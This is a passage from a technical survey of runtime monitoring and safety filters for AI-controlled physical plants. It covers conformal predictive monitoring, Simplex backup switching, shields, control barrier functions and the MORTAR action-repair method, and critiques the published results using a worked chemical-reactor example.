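Yu and colleagues also count a second alarm, at minute 10, as an early detection, which is hard to reconcile with their equation. The heater can hold any temperature between 20 and 25 °C, since a room at 20 °C can warm to 21.6 °C and a room at 25 °C can cool to 23.5 °C. A room inside that range at minute 10 can therefore still satisfy the specification, and a room outside it has already violated the specification. So the alarm was either no earlier than an ordinary monitor's or a false alarm caused by approximating the sets.

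For nonlinear plants, the computed sets are usually approximations. The monitor raises false alarms if they are too small and misses violations if they are too large. Yu and colleagues recommend the smaller sets for safety-critical systems. Total computation grows linearly with the length of the window, but the computation for each step can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. None of their four test systems had more than four state variables. Their method also excludes nested temporal operators, so it can't handle the settling requirement described earlier.

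A more basic difficulty in judging an AI controller is that a state counts as feasible if any controller could still satisfy the specification from it, even if the one in charge would not. A policy that steadily heats the reactor towards 100 °C passes the test until full cooling can no longer prevent a violation. Yu and colleagues also compute the states from which every possible input leads to satisfaction, but this condition is usually too strict. In the heated room, the monitor could confirm success only at minute 14, one minute before the end, because the computed sets for all earlier minutes were empty. Feasible sets are more useful for determining how long a backup controller could still satisfy the specification. To judge the current controller, the monitor needs a forecast of what that controller will do.

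### Forecasting from recorded trajectories

Lindemann and colleagues learn the forecast from data. Engineers record many trajectories of the plant running under its controller and use some of them to train a trajectory predictor, a program that predicts future readings from the readings so far. Any prediction method will do, and the team used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are neural networks designed for sequences. The recorded trajectories already contain the effects of the controller's actions, so the predictor needs no access to the controller's weights. However, if developers retrain the controller, the plant may behave differently, and the engineers have to record new trajectories, which an online monitor without a forecast doesn't require.

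The predictive monitor appends the forecast to the observed readings and calculates the robustness of the combined trajectory. Suppose that at minute 2 the reactor's forecasts for minutes 3 to 5 are 94, 89 and 84 °C. These match the readings of the original run, so the predicted robustness of the whole specification is again 1.

This number is positive, but if the forecast for minute 5 is two degrees too low, the system will violate the specification. The monitor has to subtract an allowance for forecast error before anyone can rely on the result. MORTAR, the action-correcting method of Wang and colleagues, uses a predicted robustness score without such an allowance.

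### Deriving the error margin

Conformal prediction calculates the allowance from the predictor's past errors. The engineers set aside K recorded trajectories, the calibration set, which the predictor never saw in training. For each one, they pretend that it is minute 2, let the predictor forecast the rest, and calculate the predicted robustness. They then calculate the true robustness from the complete recording. The score of that trajectory is

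R = predicted robustness − true robustness.

The score is positive when the forecast was too optimistic and negative when it was too pessimistic. Excess pessimism does not undermine a claim of safety.

The engineers choose a failure probability δ and sort the K scores from smallest to largest. The margin C is the score of rank ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score.

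The formula uses K+1 because the new run's unknown score is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It can exceed C only if at least 95 scores lie below it, which puts it in one of the top five places and has a probability of at most 5 in 100. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors. A bad predictor produces a large C, which makes the guarantee seldom useful, though still valid.

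The true robustness equals the predicted robustness minus the score, which leads to the theorem that Lindemann and colleagues prove:

P(true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the predicted robustness is larger than C, the lower bound is positive and the monitor certifies satisfaction at level 1 − δ.

Suppose the 95th smallest score for the reactor is 2. The lower bound at minute 2 is then 1 − 2 = −1, so the monitor doesn't certify the run. The forecast still satisfies the specification, but optimistic errors of more than one degree are too common for a 95% guarantee. The monitor can also check the temperature limit separately. Its predicted robustness is 3. If separate calibration also gives a margin of 2, the lower bound is 1, and the monitor certifies that the reactor will stay at or below 100 °C, leaving only the cooling goal in doubt.

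A stricter guarantee needs more calibration data. If the required rank is larger than K, the calibration set contains no score of that rank and C becomes infinite. A finite margin needs at least 19 calibration trajectories for δ = 0.05, 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999 for δ = 0.001. Engineers can generate thousands of trajectories in a simulator, but a chemical plant that makes one batch a day would need almost three years to record 999.

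### What the 95% refers to

The theorem assumes that the calibration trajectories and the operating trajectory come from the same distribution. If the reactor's cooling pipes have fouled since the engineers recorded the calibration runs, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Zhao and colleagues enlarge the margin to allow for a limited difference between the two distributions.

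Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all runs, including those the monitor doesn't certify. In 1,000 runs, the forecast should be too optimistic by more than C in at most about 50. If the monitor certifies 900 runs, at most about 6% of those should fail. If it certifies only 100, they could include all 50 bad forecasts, so half of the certificates could be wrong without contradicting the theorem. An engineer who wants to rely on the certificates should therefore also measure how often certified runs fail.

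The probability is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 trajectories, the true coverage for a particular set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. With 5,680 trajectories, as in one experiment by Lindemann and colleagues, it typically differs by only about 0.3 points. They used one fixed calibration set for all their tests, which is reasonable at that size.

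Each margin also applies to only one moment in the run. If the reactor's monitor issues a new 95% bound at minutes 2, 3 and 4, up to 15% of runs could receive at least one bound that is too high. The engineers can restore the 95% guarantee for the whole run by calibrating each minute's bound with δ divided by three. The bounds are then lower, so the monitor certifies fewer runs.

### One margin for the formula or one for each forecast

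Lindemann and colleagues call the calculation described so far the direct method because it applies conformal prediction directly to the formula's robustness. Their indirect method first finds an error margin for the predicted state at each future time. It then calculates the worst value of every predicate within those margins and combines the results with the usual minimum and maximum rules. Zhao and colleagues call the direct version "accurate" and the indirect version "interpretable".

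For the reactor, suppose calibration gives error margins of 2, 3 and 4 °C for the three forecasts. The margins grow because temperatures further ahead are harder to predict.

| Minute | Forecast (°C) | Range (°C) | Worst margin to T ≤ 100 | Worst margin to T ≤ 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 92 to 96 | 4 | −11 |
| 4 | 89 | 86 to 92 | 8 | −7 |
| 5 | 84 | 80 to 88 | 12 | −3 |

The temperature limit has a lower bound of 3, set by the reading of 97 °C at minute 2. The cooling goal has a lower bound of −3, so the lower bound for the whole specification is also −3, compared with −1 from the direct method. This bound is looser, but the operator can see that only the cooling goal is in doubt and that its outcome depends mainly on minute 5.

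With probability 95%, all the temperature ranges hold at the same time, so the bounds for both parts of the specification do as well. Neither method requires retraining the predictor when the specification changes. With the direct method, engineers must recalculate the scores on the calibration set, while with the indirect method they can reuse the temperature ranges.

The indirect method is looser partly because it has to keep every forecast within its range at once, which it does by dividing δ by the number of forecast steps. With three steps and δ = 0.05, each forecast may fall outside its range with probability 0.0167, and the required rank among 99 calibration scores rises from 95 to 99, the largest error in the set. With six steps, the required rank would be 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the margin would be infinite. For a forecast of 200 steps, the indirect method needs at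 least 3,999 calibration trajectories, while the direct method needs only 19.

For an AI-controlled plant, it would be sensible to calibrate a bound directly for each safety requirement and use the temperature ranges for diagnosis, because the direct bounds cause fewer needless interventions and the ranges give the operator information to act on.

### Tests on an aircraft and a self-driving car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a detailed simulation of an F-16 fighter performing a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The specification required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps (two seconds). They trained an LSTM on 1,520 flights, calibrated it on 5,680 and tested it on another 100, each with different random starting conditions. The network received only the altitude readings. With δ = 0.05, the direct method's forecast error stayed within the margin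 in 96 of the 100 test flights, close to the intended 95. Neither method certified a flight that later violated the specification. As expected, the indirect method gave lower robustness bounds.

The second test is closer to an AI controller in a plant. Two neural-network controllers steered a simulated car through a long left turn, with random noise added to their commands. One had learned by imitating examples. The other used a control barrier function, learned from expert demonstrations and meant to keep the car within a safe set of states. The first requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. The second was that whenever the car was 1.25 or more from the centre, it return within five seconds and stay close for another five. For each controller, the team used 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. They tried only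 the direct method because they had so few calibration runs.

| Controller and requirement | Runs with error within the margin (target 95) | Runs without a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, stay in lane | 95 | 99 |
| Barrier function, stay in lane | 95 | 100 |
| Imitation, return to centre | 98 | 99 |
| Barrier function, return to centre | 92 | 98 |

The 92 is within the random variation expected from 100 tests, so these results support the theorem. They are weaker evidence that the monitor is useful, because the last column also counts runs the monitor declined to certify. A monitor that never certified anything would score 100 in every row. To judge the monitor's value in a factory, an engineer would also need to know what share of the good runs it certified. All the test runs came from the same simulator as the calibration runs, so the experiments don't show what happens when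 operating conditions change.

### Margins that depend on the situation

The direct method subtracts the same margin C from every forecast made at a given minute. If the plant is easier to predict in some states than in others, C has to be large enough for the difficult runs, so the monitor withholds certificates from easy runs that should receive them.

In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative that three of them published in 2023. A network learns to predict a low and a high quantile of the robustness directly from the plant's current state. If these are the 5% and 95% quantiles, the interval between them should contain 90% of the outcomes from that state. The interval is wider where the plant is less predictable.

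The network's quantiles can be wrong, so a method called conformalized quantile regression corrects them with a calibration set. The score measures how far the true robustness lies outside the predicted interval [low, high]:

E = max(low − true, true − high).

Suppose the network predicts an interval from −1 to 2 for one calibration run. If the true robustness is −1.5, the score is 0.5. If the true robustness is 1, the score is −1, because it lies inside the interval, one unit from the nearer end. The engineers pick the score of the required rank and move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. If the chosen score is negative, the original intervals were too wide and the correction narrows them.

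The monitor also predicts a violation when the upper end of the interval is below zero, whereas the one-sided bound of Lindemann and colleagues can only fail to certify that the specification will be satisfied. However, the network in the 2023 method learns the robustness of only one formula, so engineers must retrain it whenever the specification changes.

### Several possible futures

A single forecast can mislead when the plant may behave in two very different ways. Suppose the reactor must stay below 100 °C. If its cooling valve opens, the next temperatures are 94, 89 and 84 °C, and if the valve sticks, they are 99, 102 and 106 °C. When the two cases are equally common, a predictor trained to minimise its average squared error will tend to forecast the averages, 96.5, 95.5 and 95 °C. This forecast stays below the limit, although the reactor overheats in half of the runs. Conformal calibration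 would correct for the error, but only with a margin so large that the monitor couldn't certify the runs in which the valve opens either.

Cairoli and colleagues' 2025 method, GenQPM, gives a separate robustness interval for each type of future, or mode. It trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts these trajectories by mode. For each mode, the monitor calculates the robustness of its trajectories, takes the 5% and 95% quantiles, and corrects them with calibration runs of the same mode. A new specification doesn't require retraining, because the monitor can evaluate it on the trajectories already generated.

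The team tested GenQPM on simulated signals and vehicles, with a target coverage of 90% for each mode. They compared it with a version that gives one interval for all modes together.

| Case | Width of single interval | Combined width of mode intervals | Lowest coverage in any mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% |
| Crossroad, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% |
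| Crossroad, keep clear of a car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% |
| Crossroad with car and pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% |
| Navigation around obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2% |

Splitting the modes made the intervals about half as wide in three of the five cases. For the signal, the single interval ran from about −15 to 5, so an operator could learn almost nothing from it, while the separate intervals clearly identified the safe mode. Splitting didn't help in the case of keeping clear of the car, where all the modes were safe. In the navigation case, the vehicle rarely took two of its four routes, so the method had too few examples of them and some intervals became infinite.

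Cairoli and colleagues state that every mode reached the desired coverage, but the lowest coverage values in the car and navigation cases are three to four percentage points below 90%. The shortfall is small, but it matters for the claim that the guarantee holds separately for each mode.

The method is easiest to use when the controller can choose the mode. A car that can turn left or go straight can compare the intervals and take the safer route. In a factory, the modes may be faults that nobody chooses, such as the stuck valve. The monitor would then have to rely on the worst mode that is still plausible, and engineers would need enough recorded or simulated faults to calibrate it. Faults are usually rare, like the two neglected routes in the navigation case.

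### Bounds from sets of reachable states

Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, combine learned forecasts with the robustness intervals of online monitoring. For each future time step, they compute a set that should contain the system's state. In their experiments, this set is an ellipsoid fitted to 1,500 sampled trajectories. Together, the sets form a reachable tube, which they test by running 1,500 new trajectories and counting how many leave it.

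From this count they derive a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − β over the sampled data, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new trajectories stay inside the tube. In the experiments, β was one in a billion. Conformal prediction averages over both the calibration data and the new trajectories, so an unlucky calibration set can give lower coverage than intended without any warning. In the PAC guarantee, β explicitly limits the probability of drawing such an unlucky set.

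To monitor a specification, an optimisation program finds the smallest and largest margin of each predicate over each set, and the interval rules combine these margins. The table of temperature ranges can serve as a tube for the reactor. The temperature limit has the interval [3, 3]. The cooling goal's margin ranges from −3, if the reactor is at 88 °C at minute 5, to 5, if it is at 80 °C. The whole specification therefore has the interval [−3, 3]. The verdict is still undecided, but the interval is much narrower than the [−50, 3] that the online monitor gave without a forecast.

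The first experiment used a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay below 1.5 metres, remain above 0.85 metres after the first second, and avoid moving and rotating fast at the same time. For a five-second flight, pacSTL gave a robustness interval of [0.035, 0.131], which should contain the robustness values of at least 90.9% of flights. An interval fitted directly to the robustness values of sampled flights was tighter, at [0.063, 0.120], and covered at least 97.8% of flights. Both intervals are entirely positive, so both methods predict that the drone will satisfy its specification.

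As with the methods of Lindemann and colleagues, the direct calculation gives the better bound. But with pacSTL, engineers can reuse the tube, so they need no new flights if the height limit changes. Evaluating the specification this way took 0.4 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for the direct calculation, which spent most of that time generating new samples. Krasowski and colleagues also checked 150,000 further quadrotor flights and found that the robustness of every one lay inside the interval, so the guaranteed 90.9% was very cautious.

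They tried to improve the guarantee by counting errors only at the two moments that determine the ends of the interval. In a ship-navigation example, this lowered the permitted share of exceptions from 4.1% to an average of 3.6%. For the quadrotor, it raised the share from 9.1% to 13.8%, because the calculation adds the errors at the two moments. The refinement also assumes that the true robustness bounds come from the same moments. This assumption held for all the sampled quadrotor flights but not for all the ships.

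The ship example shows how an operator might use an undecided verdict. Two vessels approached each other head-on, and one of them monitored a formula describing a dangerous encounter, so here a positive value meant danger. Each evaluation extended 2.5 seconds into the future and took 82 milliseconds on average. In two runs, the vessel began to evade as soon as the upper end of the interval became positive, when danger was possible. In two others, it waited until the whole interval was positive and danger was practically certain. The cautious runs took 142 time steps, and the others took 147.

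For the reactor's temperature limit, where a positive value means safety, the equivalent cautious rule is to act as soon as the lower end of the interval falls below zero. This treats an undecided verdict as unsafe. The wider the interval, the more often the rule will interrupt a controller that would have stayed within the limit.

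## Correcting or replacing actions predicted to violate the specification

A monitor can predict a violation but cannot prevent it alone. If the reactor's monitor warns at minute 2 that the temperature will pass 100 °C and the AI controller keeps heating, the reactor still overheats. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) add in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that by the time a monitor detects that a physical system is about to violate its specification, it may be too late for any action to prevent the violation. Monitoring specification satisfaction therefore protects people only if something corrects or replaces the controller's action while a safe action still exists.

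Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, list several responses that engineers can attach to a monitor: a controlled stop, a switch to a redundant component (ideally a simple controller without AI), and operation at reduced performance, such as a lower speed. In 100 difficult simulated driving scenarios, their pedestrian detector broke its STL requirement in 31, and the monitor flagged 29 of these. This result doesn't show how often braking at the alarm would have avoided a collision. Yang and Wang also warn that an unnecessary response, such as sudden braking on a clear road, creates its own danger.

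The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines a "safety filter" as any mechanism that checks each proposed command and modifies or replaces the unsafe ones. Safety filters differ mainly in what knowledge of the plant they require, and their guarantees are only as reliable as that knowledge.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the AI controller with a backup controller simple enough for engineers to analyse. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) says the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A decision module leaves the AI controller in charge as long as the backup could still recover the plant, and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

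The guarantee depends on knowing the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to bring the plant to its target. Control engineers often find part of this region with a Lyapunov function V(x), an energy-like measure that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls continuously while the backup runs. If V falls throughout the set where V(x) ≤ c, a plant that starts in the set cannot leave it. The set must also exclude every state that violates the specification, because the plant could otherwise pass through one on its way to the target.

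Suppose the reactor's backup controller opens the cooling valve fully, but the temperature can rise another 4 °C before the cooling takes effect. The backup can then keep the reactor at or below 100 °C only if it takes over at 96 °C or lower. If the AI controller can raise the temperature by 5 °C between readings, a module that checks once a minute has to switch to the backup at any reading above 91 °C. In the original run, which peaked at 97 °C and satisfied the specification, the module would have switched at minute 1, when the reactor was at 93 °C. If a better analysis showed that the temperature could rise at most 1 °C before the cooling took effect, the switching threshold would be 94 °C and the AI controller would have kept control for another minute. The module interrupts the AI controller unnecessarily in any recoverable state that the analysis fails to identify as recoverable.

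Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce these interruptions on a mobile robot that follows a path. They first prove that the backup controller works in a small core region, then calculate which surrounding states lead into the core and add those to the region. They repeat this for different ranges of the system's parameters, so the decision module can use the region that fits the present conditions instead of a single worst-case region. The module can also choose among several backup controllers.

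All the heavy computation happens before operation. The decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, less than a tenth of the time between control actions. On the physical robot, Jäger and colleagues used it to protect a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating examples. They report that the architecture maintained safety when they injected faults. This is some of the most relevant evidence for using Simplex with an AI controller, although a path-following robot has far simpler dynamics than most process plants.

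Nesti and colleagues tested two other physical systems, a small rover and a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. In each, isolation software divides one circuit board into two parts. The neural network runs in one part under an ordinary operating system. The other part handles the sensors and actuators and runs the monitor and backup controller, so the backup can also take over when the network's output arrives late. For the pendulum, the switching rule comes from a Lyapunov function. For the rover, equations covering every dangerous situation were too hard to write, so the team set limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. These limits don't prove that the backup controller can recover. The team reports that switching to the backup prevented faults caused by the neural network in both systems.

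They also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable. A common remedy is to use separate thresholds for switching to the backup and for returning control to the AI controller. The reactor's module, for example, might switch to the backup above 91 °C and switch back only below 85 °C.

When a specification has deadlines, the decision module needs more information than the plant's state. A closed relief valve is acceptable half a second after a high-pressure alarm but violates the specification after two seconds, even if the pressure hasn't changed. Abate and colleagues therefore combine the plant's state with the state of the monitor, which records how far each requirement has progressed. Their "high assurance region" contains every combination of the two states from which the backup controller can satisfy the specification indefinitely.

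The AI controller may leave this region if it can show a way back. At each step, the decision module does the following:

1. It asks the AI controller for its planned inputs, up to a fixed number of steps ahead.
2. It simulates the plant and the monitor under this plan.
3. If the plan leads back to the high assurance region without a violation, the module applies the first input and stores the rest.
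4. If not, the module applies the inputs it stored at the previous step, which return the plant to the region, and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently.

The module verified the stored inputs one step earlier, so a safe route is always available. The basic proof assumes an exact model without disturbances, and Abate and colleagues extend the architecture to bounded disturbances. Most neural policies return only one action at a time, so engineers would have to run the policy inside the simulation to obtain its plan. The method also covers only safety properties. In their view, guaranteeing a goal with no deadline would be essentially the same as designing the controller from scratch.

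Some machines have an obvious backup action, such as stopping. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a simulated car for which standing still is always safe, so a filter that simulates the car braking to a stop before accepting an action is provably valid in those tests. The paper's neural filter, which estimates safety directly from the state, has no such proof. Many robot cells can also stop safely, but a reactor in the middle of a heat-producing reaction can't, because the reaction continues after the heater switches off. Its backup controller has to keep controlling the reaction, and engineers have to prove that it can.

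### Shields built from the specification

A shield checks the controller's output and, if the output would violate the specification, corrects it within the same clock cycle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for Real*, generate the shield from the specification alone, without the controller's code or weights, so the same shield works with any controller.

Their program treats correction as a game between two players. The first player chooses the inputs and the controller's outputs and tries to cause a violation. The second sees each output and may replace it. The program searches for a strategy that lets the second player prevent every violation, whatever the first does, and this strategy becomes the shield. The guarantee holds however badly the controller behaves, because the search covers all its possible outputs. If several corrections would work, the shield uses the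 one closest to the original output.

Earlier shields handled only true-or-false signals. Wu and colleagues give the example of an engine whose relative air-to-fuel error must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. A shield that treats these limits as two unrelated statements may require an error that is both above 0.2 and below 0.02. Their program removes such impossible combinations while it builds the shield. During operation, a solver then chooses the numerical values, favoring smooth signals because a correction that jumps from −0.19 to 0.19 could satisfy the 0.2 limit and still be useless in an engine. They report that the shield produced corrections quickly in all their applications, including the engine, a group of drones and a water tank.

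The guarantee covers only the signals that the shield writes. This is enough for a rule about commands, such as "the heater must be off whenever the cooling valve is closed". But the air-to-fuel ratio is a physical quantity, and correcting the number that represents it doesn't change the mixture in the cylinders. Similarly, a shield can't enforce T ≤ 100 by correcting the temperature reading. It has to change the heating or cooling command, which requires a model of how the plant responds. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier shield for reinforcement learning used an abstract model for this, and that such models are hard to build when a plant has many states and possible actions.

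### Keeping the specification satisfiable

A filter with a model of the plant can check whether each proposed action still leaves a way to satisfy the specification. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) defines Q as the best robustness that later actions could achieve after the proposed one. If Q is at least zero, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. If Q is exact and the specification is satisfiable at the start, the specification stays satisfiable whatever the controller proposes.

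Suppose the reactor's contents must cool to 85 °C by minute 5 because they next flow into a vessel that can't withstand a higher temperature. At minute 3 the temperature is 94 °C, and full cooling lowers it by 5 °C a minute. The AI controller proposes an action that would lower it by only 3 °C over the next minute. The lowest possible temperature at minute 5 would then be 86 °C, so Q is −1 and the filter rejects the action. Full cooling has the highest Q because it leads to 84 °C.

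The method Baird and Coogan propose in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications* instead changes the action as little as possible. In the example, it would lower the temperature by 4 °C in the next minute, since full cooling could then still reach exactly 85 °C. The AI controller keeps more influence, but the plant has no margin left, so engineers who use this approach should probably require a positive robustness value instead of zero.

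At each step, Baird and Coogan's program calculates a plan for the next N inputs. It minimises the difference between the controller's proposal and the first input of the plan, under three conditions:

- The planned states must follow the plant's equation.
- The specification must have a robustness of at least zero at every starting moment the plan can affect, including recent ones.
- The plan must end in a "persistently safe" set of states.

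The recent past matters because some earlier evaluations of the specification are still undecided. In the paper's example, an output must stay between 0.9 and 1.1, but it may leave this band for up to two seconds if it then returns and stays inside for two seconds. If the output left the band one second ago, it has one second left to return. The program can't determine this from the present state alone.

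Without the last condition, a plan for a car could satisfy every requirement for two seconds and end at full speed just in front of a wall. A persistently safe set comes with a known control strategy that satisfies the specification indefinitely from any state in the set. If the current plan ends in such a set, the program has at least one solution at the next step, namely the rest of the plan followed by the known strategy. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a safe input always exists, a property called persistent feasibility.

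Baird and Coogan find the set in the example with a calculation like the one Yu and colleagues use for feasible sets, except that the result has to hold forever. They start with all states in which the output is inside the band and repeatedly remove those from which every permitted input leads out of the remaining set. They remove a state at the upper edge with a positive speed immediately, because the output can't stop before it leaves the band.

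The tests used a simulated object with a position, a speed and limited acceleration. Each decision took about 0.01 seconds with a one-second time step and 0.04 seconds with a quarter-second step. Both are fast enough, but shorter steps mean more steps in each window, and this type of optimisation problem can get harder very quickly as steps are added. Baird and Coogan accept that such methods suit only short time windows and fairly simple formulas. Their guarantee also assumes an exact model without disturbances.

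In one simulation of minimal correction, the unfiltered controller always commanded full acceleration. The filtered output stayed at 1.1 for two seconds, moved to 2.1 for two seconds, and then returned to 1.1. An output of 2.1 is far outside the band, but the specification limited only the length of an excursion, not its size. A filter that changes as little as possible lets an aggressive controller do anything the specification permits. In another test, Baird and Coogan added a rule about values above 1.3, and the output then exceeded 1.3 only once, for less than two seconds.

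If the specification is impossible to satisfy from the start, no filter can help. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) checks whether the actuators are strong enough to satisfy an STL formula. If they aren't, the procedure extends the deadlines and, if the permitted extensions aren't enough, reduces the safety requirements. That may be useful during design, but an engineer should approve every change before operation begins.

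### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids planning many steps ahead by limiting how fast the plant may approach a boundary. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In discrete time, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For the reactor, take h = 100 − T and γ = 0.5, so that the margin may at most halve each minute. A reactor at 90 °C can then reach at most 95 °C after one minute and 97.5 °C after two, and it never passes 100 °C. At each step, the filter uses the action closest to the controller's proposal that meets the condition.

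This guarantee holds only if every safe state has at least one permitted action that meets the condition. With the slow cooling valve described above, h = 100 − T fails this requirement, because a reactor at 98 °C may heat up by another 4 °C whatever the filter does. Engineers would need a function that also accounts for the delay. Jäger and colleagues call the construction of valid barrier functions for nonlinear systems with limited actuators an open problem. They add that the optimisation can take unpredictably long for some systems, and that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that the filters depend on a correct model and knowledge of the full state. Many plants can't measure every relevant variable, such as the temperature deep inside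 a reactor.

Predictive safety filters, as described in *Physical AI*, look further ahead by checking whether the proposed command still allows a backup trajectory that respects all the limits and ends in a safe set. Baird and Coogan's method has the same structure but uses an STL formula instead of simple limits. The survey adds that a filter needs recent state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. That fallback is often a simple backup controller, so a plant with a predictive filter may still need much of the Simplex architecture.

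Most filters either accept an action or correct it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to this all-or-nothing rule. A filter can instead blend the AI controller's action with a backup controller's, giving the backup more weight as the system nears danger. This makes the commands smoother, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting actions can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

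### Repairing actions with a learned model

MORTAR is the clearest example of using predicted specification satisfaction to correct an AI controller. It doesn't require the plant's equations or the controller's weights. A small neural network predicts the robustness of a whole run from one state and one proposed action, and also guides the correction.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated industrial robot arm with five tasks: reaching a point, stacking a cube, inserting a peg into a hole, balancing a ball on a tray and catching a ball. For each task, they trained two controllers with reinforcement learning, one using the PPO algorithm and one using TRPO. They recorded 5,000 runs of 300 steps for each controller to train the prediction network. Well-trained controllers seldom fail, so the team added random noise to the actions to obtain enough failures. For the PPO controller that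 inserted the peg, the noise reduced the success rate from 0.82 to 0.43.

Wang and colleagues labelled all 300 state-action pairs in each recorded run with that run's single robustness value. This is crude, because if a bad movement at step 290 makes the robot fail, a sensible movement at step 10 gets the same negative score. Training on thousands of runs partly corrects for this, since sensible early movements also occur in successful runs. But the network then learns roughly what score tends to follow a given situation under the noisy controller, while the controller in operation has no added noise.

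During operation, the network M predicts a score M(s, a) for each state s and proposed action a. If the score reaches a threshold, which was 0 in the experiments, the robot carries out the action unchanged. Otherwise, the program looks for a change p such that

threshold ≤ M(s, a + p) ≤ ψ_max.

The upper limit ψ_max is the average training score plus two standard deviations. This limit is meant to stop the program from choosing actions so cautious that the robot neglects its task. The program also keeps the action within the range seen in the training data.

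To find p, the program calculates the gradient, which shows how the predicted score changes with each part of the action. It uses the gradient to adjust the action and bring the score closer to ψ_max, stopping when the score is in the permitted range or after three iterations. It then multiplies the change by a fixed factor to avoid jerky movements. The published algorithm doesn't check the score again after this scaling, so the robot may carry out an action that the network still predicts to be unsafe.

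The search method comes from research on adversarial examples, where researchers use it to find small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. A repaired action may therefore get a high score because it is safe, or because the network is wrong about it. Some of the paper's results are consistent with the second possibility. When the team replaced the search method with Nelder-Mead, a standard optimisation algorithm, the PPO controller's success at inserting the peg fell from 0.82 to 0.74 with three iterations and to 0.68 with 100. On some other tasks, longer searches improved the outcome.

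The prediction networks classified between 83% and 94% of the test data correctly. Even at this accuracy, they can trigger many unnecessary repairs when failures are rare. The network for the PPO ball-balancing controller was right about 86% of the time, and the controller succeeded in 98% of its runs. If the same error rate applied in operation to actions from both failing and successful runs, about 20 of every 1,000 actions would belong to failing runs. The network would flag about 17 of those, along with roughly 140 of the 980 actions from successful runs.

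The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the specification with the original controller, with an older repair method called SafeExp, and with MORTAR. The strict specifications allow a smaller distance from the target.

| Task | PPO original | PPO SafeExp | PPO MORTAR | TRPO original | TRPO SafeExp | TRPO MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach point | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
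| Stack cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00* | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Insert peg | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Balance ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Catch ball | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Reach point, strict | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Stack cube, strict | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Balance ball, strict | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

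*The paper gives 0.99 for this controller elsewhere.

The best result came in peg insertion with the TRPO controller, where failures fell from eight in 100 runs to two. Strict ball balancing with PPO improved from 0.21 to 0.29, but the robot still failed in most runs. Many of the other changes are only one to three percentage points. The values are averages over three random seeds, without error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

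The TRPO controller's success rate on ball balancing fell from 1.00 to 0.93. Wang and colleagues nevertheless state that MORTAR achieved the highest success rate on every task under the standard specifications. Another table in their paper lists 1.00 for the same task and controller, so one of the two figures may be a misprint. If the 0.93 is correct, the repairs caused failures in a controller that previously had none on this task.

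A repair method can make a controller much worse. SafeExp uses a linear model to predict the effect of each action, and adjusts the action if the predicted effect is unsafe. In strict point reaching with TRPO, it reduced the success rate from 0.71 to 0.21. Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear model is too simple for a robot arm. MORTAR did at least as well as SafeExp in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but this is weak evidence that MORTAR helps, because SafeExp often made the original controller worse. Before engineers use any repair method, they should measure how many successful runs it turns into failures.

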